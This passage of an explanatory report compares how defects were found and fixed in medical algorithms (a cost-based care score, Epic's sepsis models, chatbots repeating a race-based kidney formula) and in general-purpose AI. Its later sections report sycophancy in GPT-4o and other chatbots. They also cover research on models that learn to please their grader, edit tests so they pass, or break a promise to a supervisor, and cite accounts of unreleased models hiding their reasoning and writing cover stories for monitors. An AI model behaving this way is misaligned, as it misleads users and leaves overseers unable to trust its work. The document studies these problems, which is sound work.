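| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model found more of the sickest patients but fewer of the most expensive ones, which matters because the programs are partly meant to save money.

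The study's best-known estimate is larger, with the Black share of automatically selected patients rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software has to predict in advance, so a real model would probably raise the share by less.

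Doctors corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer responded constructively in private. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a label combining health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. So a promising fix existed by the time the study appeared in October 2019.

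In public, the company was more defensive. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the score as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes UnitedHealth's statement that the model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The statement was true, but hospitals were using the score to find sick people.

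Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the new label in a future version. Neither their study nor UnitedHealth's statement shows whether hospitals ever received it, so the time to correction is unknown.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic's record software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), so hundreds of hospitals could easily add the model.

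In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's records. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Since 7% of the patients had sepsis, only about one in eight patients with an alert had it.

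The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the independent studies and got 0.65. According to the review, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

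Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, though these were only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

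The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise. The model also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection, when an alert is of little use. In 2024 Michigan researchers found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Like the cost score, Epic's model was trained on what hospitals did and billed for, which is an imperfect record of who was ill.

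The model was also less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore could not assume that either Epic's accuracy figure or Michigan's applied to its own patients.

### The revised sepsis model

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Michael Sjoding, who led the 2020 oximeter study, was one of the researchers. The second row of the table assumes a threshold at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

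| Range across four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model was better at every site, but 74% to 87% of the patients with alerts still did not have sepsis. Its scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has had no blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan.

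The AUC also depends on whether researchers judge the model on whole hospital stays or on individual scores. The figures in the table are for whole stays, and they count sepsis as detected if any score before its onset was high enough. A patient who stays for two weeks gets more than 1,300 scores, any of which could cross the threshold. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, the revised model's AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83.

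In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model at Mass General Brigham for five and a half months without showing the scores to doctors. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions of sepsis. For one definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar check, so it is unclear how much the revised model still depends on doctors' suspicions.

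Hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 organizations were using the original model and 78 the new one in May 2025. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new model and more than 100 organizations still used the original, according to Wong and colleagues. So more than half of the organizations had not switched nearly three years after Epic released a better model and four years after the Michigan study.

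Part of the reason is probably the work involved. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 visits. Hospitals also commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues point out, and a hospital that has never measured the old model's accuracy has little reason to replace it.

### Chatbots and the old kidney formula

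The main American kidney organizations recommended a formula that does not use race in September 2021. Almost two years later, for *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine medical questions, five times each. Two doctors checked every answer for discredited claims about race.

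When the researchers asked "How do I calculate eGFR?", both OpenAI models sometimes included race, although the question had not mentioned it. Some answers justified this with the claim that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore higher creatinine. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question specified a Black man or woman. They also invented some equations.

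Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models picked up old claims from the internet and textbooks. This probably explains the kidney formula, because the race multiplier had been standard for two decades and many laboratories still used it in 2022. The researchers go too far in calling the claim about muscle false, since a national survey found a difference in average muscle mass. But a chatbot in 2023 should have given the 2021 formula.

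The harm from this answer was probably small, because laboratories calculate eGFR themselves and doctors rarely need to ask how. Invented equations seem more worrying, since a doctor can't look them up and see that they are out of date.

The companies have since replaced all four models, so the answers may have changed even if nobody worked on this problem. *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of how language models explain childhood obesity, still cites the 2023 result as an example of bias in leading commercial models. But that result cannot show how current chatbots answer the kidney question, so someone would have to ask it again.

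Such a test would be easy to run, but a few answers without the old formula would be weak evidence that the chatbot never gives it. If a chatbot gives the old formula one time in five, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it won't do so in five attempts. A company can also change the model soon after the test.

### Models trained on oximeter readings

An oximeter's error can enter a new model through the input data or through the label the model learns to predict. Epic's revised sepsis model uses vital signs, which normally include oxygen saturation. If the oximeter shows 92% for a patient whose true saturation is 88%, the model receives a reading that makes the patient look healthier than they are.

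*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model trained to estimate oxygen saturation from breathing, which radio signals can record without touching the patient. The oximeter readings used as the correct answers were higher on average for Black than for White participants, as one would expect from the known error. The model's estimates differed less between the two groups.

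A likely reason is that skin color is hard to infer from breathing, so the model could not learn whose readings were too high. Suppose the readings are 1.5 points too high for Black participants and correct for everyone else, and a fifth of the participants are Black. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will learn to add about 0.3 points to everyone's estimate. This narrows the gap but spreads the error to people whose readings were right. A model that also received the patient's race or a picture of their skin could learn to reproduce the full 1.5 points.

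The study compared the model's estimates with oximeter readings, not with arterial blood measurements, so it could not establish that the new estimates were more accurate. Some of the difference between the groups might have been real.

Correcting the readings before training is also difficult. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters read an average of 2.60 points too high in Black patients and 1.71 points too high across all patients. The gap in error between Black and White patients grew at lower readings, so subtracting a fixed number from every Black patient's reading would correct too little at low readings, where accuracy matters most.

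Oximeter error affects some decisions more than others. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used two large sets of intensive-care records to separate the effect of this error from other ways a patient's race might influence treatment. They found that the error had minimal impact on how often doctors used invasive ventilation. This is plausible for intensive care, where staff don't rely on the oximeter alone, but less reassuring for software that acts on a fixed cut-off.

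A check for racial bias in a model may miss the problem, because the check often relies on the same records. Wong and colleagues found that race alone explained no major differences in the revised sepsis model's accuracy. But they counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so if doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis, the study would treat a low score as correct. They acknowledge that their method leaves out untreated cases. This omission could hide a racial difference if doctors overlook sepsis more often in Black patients. The gap in follow-up care that Alsan's group found among veterans gives some reason to worry that they do.

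### Who has to find the defects

In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Ziad Obermeyer says of the cost score that "no one caught it", not the manufacturer, the hospitals or the doctors. He sees a clear case for regulation but thinks it is hard to say what regulators should require. They can require that a toaster not explode and that a drug do more good than harm, but they have no equally simple test for an algorithm.

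The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on how manufacturers should manage AI-enabled medical devices throughout their lifecycle. Taylor reports that the agency considers finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, ahead of the oximeter guidance, and also plans to draft advice on generative AI. But the guidance is for medical devices, which probably don't include general-purpose chatbots or scores that allocate places in a care program.

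A 2024 federal rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals that receive federal money. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital searching for such tools would quickly find the old kidney formula. It could easily overlook the cost score, which did not use race, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

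Since January 2025, another federal rule has required makers of certified health-record software to tell users how their predictive tools were developed and tested. Hospitals could have learned from such disclosures that Epic's first sepsis model relied on billing codes. But in December 2025, the federal health department proposed dropping the requirement.

The European Union has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include some medical software. A 2026 amendment moved the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

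### Which barriers recur

The most persistent barrier is an accuracy test that misses the defect. UnitedHealth could truthfully say its score predicted cost, and Epic could cite good results against billing codes, just as oximeter manufacturers could say their devices met the FDA's standard. Outsiders found each problem by comparing the output with a measure closer to the patient's actual condition.

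Responsibility was again divided. Epic expected hospitals to choose thresholds and tune the model, but many hospitals installed such tools without checking them. Nobody had to confirm that the model worked on a hospital's own patients before it began producing alerts.

Lack of a replacement was less of an obstacle than it was for oximeters. UnitedHealth had a promising new label before the study appeared, and Epic released a better model within two years of the Michigan study. But switching was harder than one might expect for software, because training the revised sepsis model requires local data and staff.

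Patients' lack of influence cannot explain why the sepsis model was replaced so slowly, since it worked badly for patients of every race. Their lack of influence may have mattered more for the cost score, because people who did not get extra care had no way of knowing that they would have been selected if the score had used a different label.

The sepsis dispute was partly a sincere disagreement, because doctors use several definitions of sepsis and a model can look good by one and mediocre by another. The finding about the cost score was harder to dispute once the manufacturer had confirmed it in its own data.

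Software has an advantage over oximeters because its scores stay in the hospital's records, and researchers can test them on thousands of past patients without drawing blood. But they need access to those records, and to explain an error they often also need the model's inputs and label. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of these for the cost score and called this access a rare opportunity, because most companies keep such details secret.

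## Known defects in general-purpose AI

Each hospital that wanted Epic's better sepsis model had to train it on its own records, and many were slow to switch. By contrast, the company behind a chatbot can change it for every user within days. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. But a study published in 2026 still found a lot of flattery in leading chatbots. Developers know that training can teach a model to give whatever answers score highly, and they have no reliable way to prevent this.

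### The GPT-4o update

Researchers had documented sycophancy, a chatbot's excessive agreement with its users, well before the update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. OpenAI's published rules for its models also discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI updated the model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked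 beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A slight preference for flattery can have a large effect because training repeats it many times. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training spreads traits that nobody meant to reward:

change in average trait = covariance of reinforcement and trait

Here, reinforcement means the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and each step multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.2. The share of flattering answers is about 12% after one step and 81% after 20.

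Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills such as math, coding and chat, and gave the new version to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users.

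OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to expose the defect because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

The rollout of the new version of GPT‑4o began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognized could endanger mental health. By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week.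 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The software developer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer account of May 2, which he compared to a good report on a technical outage.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let bad behavior block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible and address the mistake. But OpenAI's account includes no numerical limit for sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell whether a later model would pass.

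OpenAI rolled back the April update quickly, partly because it had a better version to return to. The rollback removed the flattery that the update had added, but not any that the earlier version already had.

### Flattery in 2026

The most detailed evidence on flattery comes from a study of 11 models that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave the models real requests for personal advice and compared the answers with people's. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the study, Lee (2026) reports that people approved of the user's behavior in 39% of cases and the models in about 88% on average, a difference of 49 percentage points. English-language reports often wrote "49% more often", which would put the models at about 58%. Lee's reading fits the other figures better, since the most approving model, Meta's Llama, reached 94%,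 which Korean press reports put at 55 points above the human average.

The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters had blamed the poster in every story, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relies on user ratings would therefore tend to keep this flaw.

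The study can't have covered models released after March 2026, and the evidence on newer ones is more limited. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly gave up established climate facts when users objected. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated objections got chatbots to agree that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati says companies have made substantial changes since then. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* says five informal tests tell "a different story" from users who find ChatGPT as flattering as ever.

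These results can all be right, because sycophancy covers several behaviors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests separately for giving up a correct answer under pressure, adopting a user's opinions on topics such as politics, and what it calls social sycophancy, which includes excessively validating how users see themselves. A company could train a model to keep saying that the Earth is round when users disagree, but the model could still tell people that they were right to lie to their partner.

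Developers fix many other known weaknesses. Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study that tracked published weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average about 16 months after the first paper on them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. These corrections came far faster than those to the kidney formula or the oximeter. But three weaknesses grew, including agreeing with users, probably in part because flattery pleases people while invented references annoy them.

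### Models that learn to please the grader

In much of today's reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's work, for example by checking whether its code passes a set of tests. Training can teach the model to do what the developers intended or to produce whatever the grader rewards. Researchers call the second result reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

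*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or its user. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, could not rely on telling a model in a prompt what its grader preferred, because models may recognize this as a test. When they tried it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users wanted.

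So they changed what the model had learned. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

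grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of that style when the other authority prefers it)

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The two authorities have to disagree because otherwise a model may infer that they want the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a style and reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law.

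The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained until they cheated by editing the tests for their own code. After this training, the average gap had risen from 33 points to 86 in the model that learned to cheat more thoroughly and from 2 to 15 in the other, which suggests that the method measures something real.

They then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. The gap in the grader's favor grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

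The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. In one version of the fake documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other version these were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
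|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A company that tested only this condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported an independent attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and found no such effect. This might mean some kinds of training don't produce reward-seeking. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the o3 study, had warned that a negative result on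 a new model could also mean the fake documents had not worked well. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is credible but narrow.

A developer can't remove reward-seeking the way a laboratory deletes a race term. If the developer penalizes broken promises, the model may learn to keep promises or may learn only that this particular grader punishes breaking them, and both lessons earn the same score. The usual remedy for a learned shortcut is more varied training, but this could backfire because optimizing for the grader's score works in almost every task. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a simple mathematical model of training, suggests that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely.

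### What developers have done since

Højmark and colleagues recommended checking models for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. OpenAI and Apollo are continuing the research together, and Apollo has announced a joint pilot project toward "embedded evaluations". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. So far this research mostly diagnoses the problem, though it may lead to a remedy.

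Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed more than oximeter manufacturers did. They publish system cards, long reports on the testing of their major models, and some of the findings are unflattering. Højmark and colleagues cite one in which Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published the result. In one of its standard setups, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. No oximeter maker in the 1990s is known to have published anything so damaging about its own product, but the AI companies still released these models.

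The companies also hold some models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said some unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources also described models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

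OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This seems right, since Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models.

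The sources are anonymous, so the report is better evidence that staff are worried than of how dangerous the models are. Still, it counts against the most pessimistic comparison with oximeters, because employees are objecting before release and at least some of the models remain unreleased.

### How the conditions compare

AI developers have an advantage in speed and information. OpenAI discovered the GPT-4o problem within two days from usage data and user feedback, whereas the complaints sent to the FDA never revealed the oximeter error. But a developer can only update models that it runs itself. Anyone can download Llama, the most approving model in the Stanford study, and Meta can't correct the copies people already have, just as a manufacturer can't remotely recalibrate an old oximeter. Businesses that build products on a model may also prefer to keep the version they have tested, even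 if a newer one flatters less.

Average scores can hide a defect in AI, as they did in oximeters. If an update pleases most users but encourages a few in a mental health crisis to do something dangerous, its average rating may still rise. If the defect is flattery, even looking separately at ratings from the people it harms might not reveal it, because they may like the answers too.

The biggest difference from the medical cases is that many people enjoy a chatbot that takes their side, whereas no patient wanted a falsely high oxygen reading. A company that makes its chatbot more critical could lose users to a competitor. Competition can also discourage flattery, since people who find it irritating can easily switch, and user feedback did help to end the April episode. The incentive is worse for reward-seeking, because the training that seems to cause it also makes models more capable, so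 a company that cuts back on this training when others don't may fall behind. Industry-wide limits would reduce this problem, and Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly promoted a proposal for them.

Secrecy hinders research on chatbot flattery less than it hindered research on oximeters, because anyone can question a chatbot, whereas testing an oximeter requires arterial blood. To study reward-seeking, however, researchers need checkpoints from the middle of training. Højmark and colleagues had them because OpenAI took part in the study. If another company refused to share its checkpoints, outsiders would be in much the same position as Kryger when he asked oximeter makers for their calibration data.

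Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the April update, and OpenAI alone decided to withdraw it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the case to identify areas that may need more oversight. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, but a regulator that ordered a fix would need a way to check whether the company had made it. The FDA's power over oximeters did little good while its test was too lenient. A test for flattery seems feasible, since researchers already have several, but one for reward-seeking would have to work even on models that can recognize when they are being tested.
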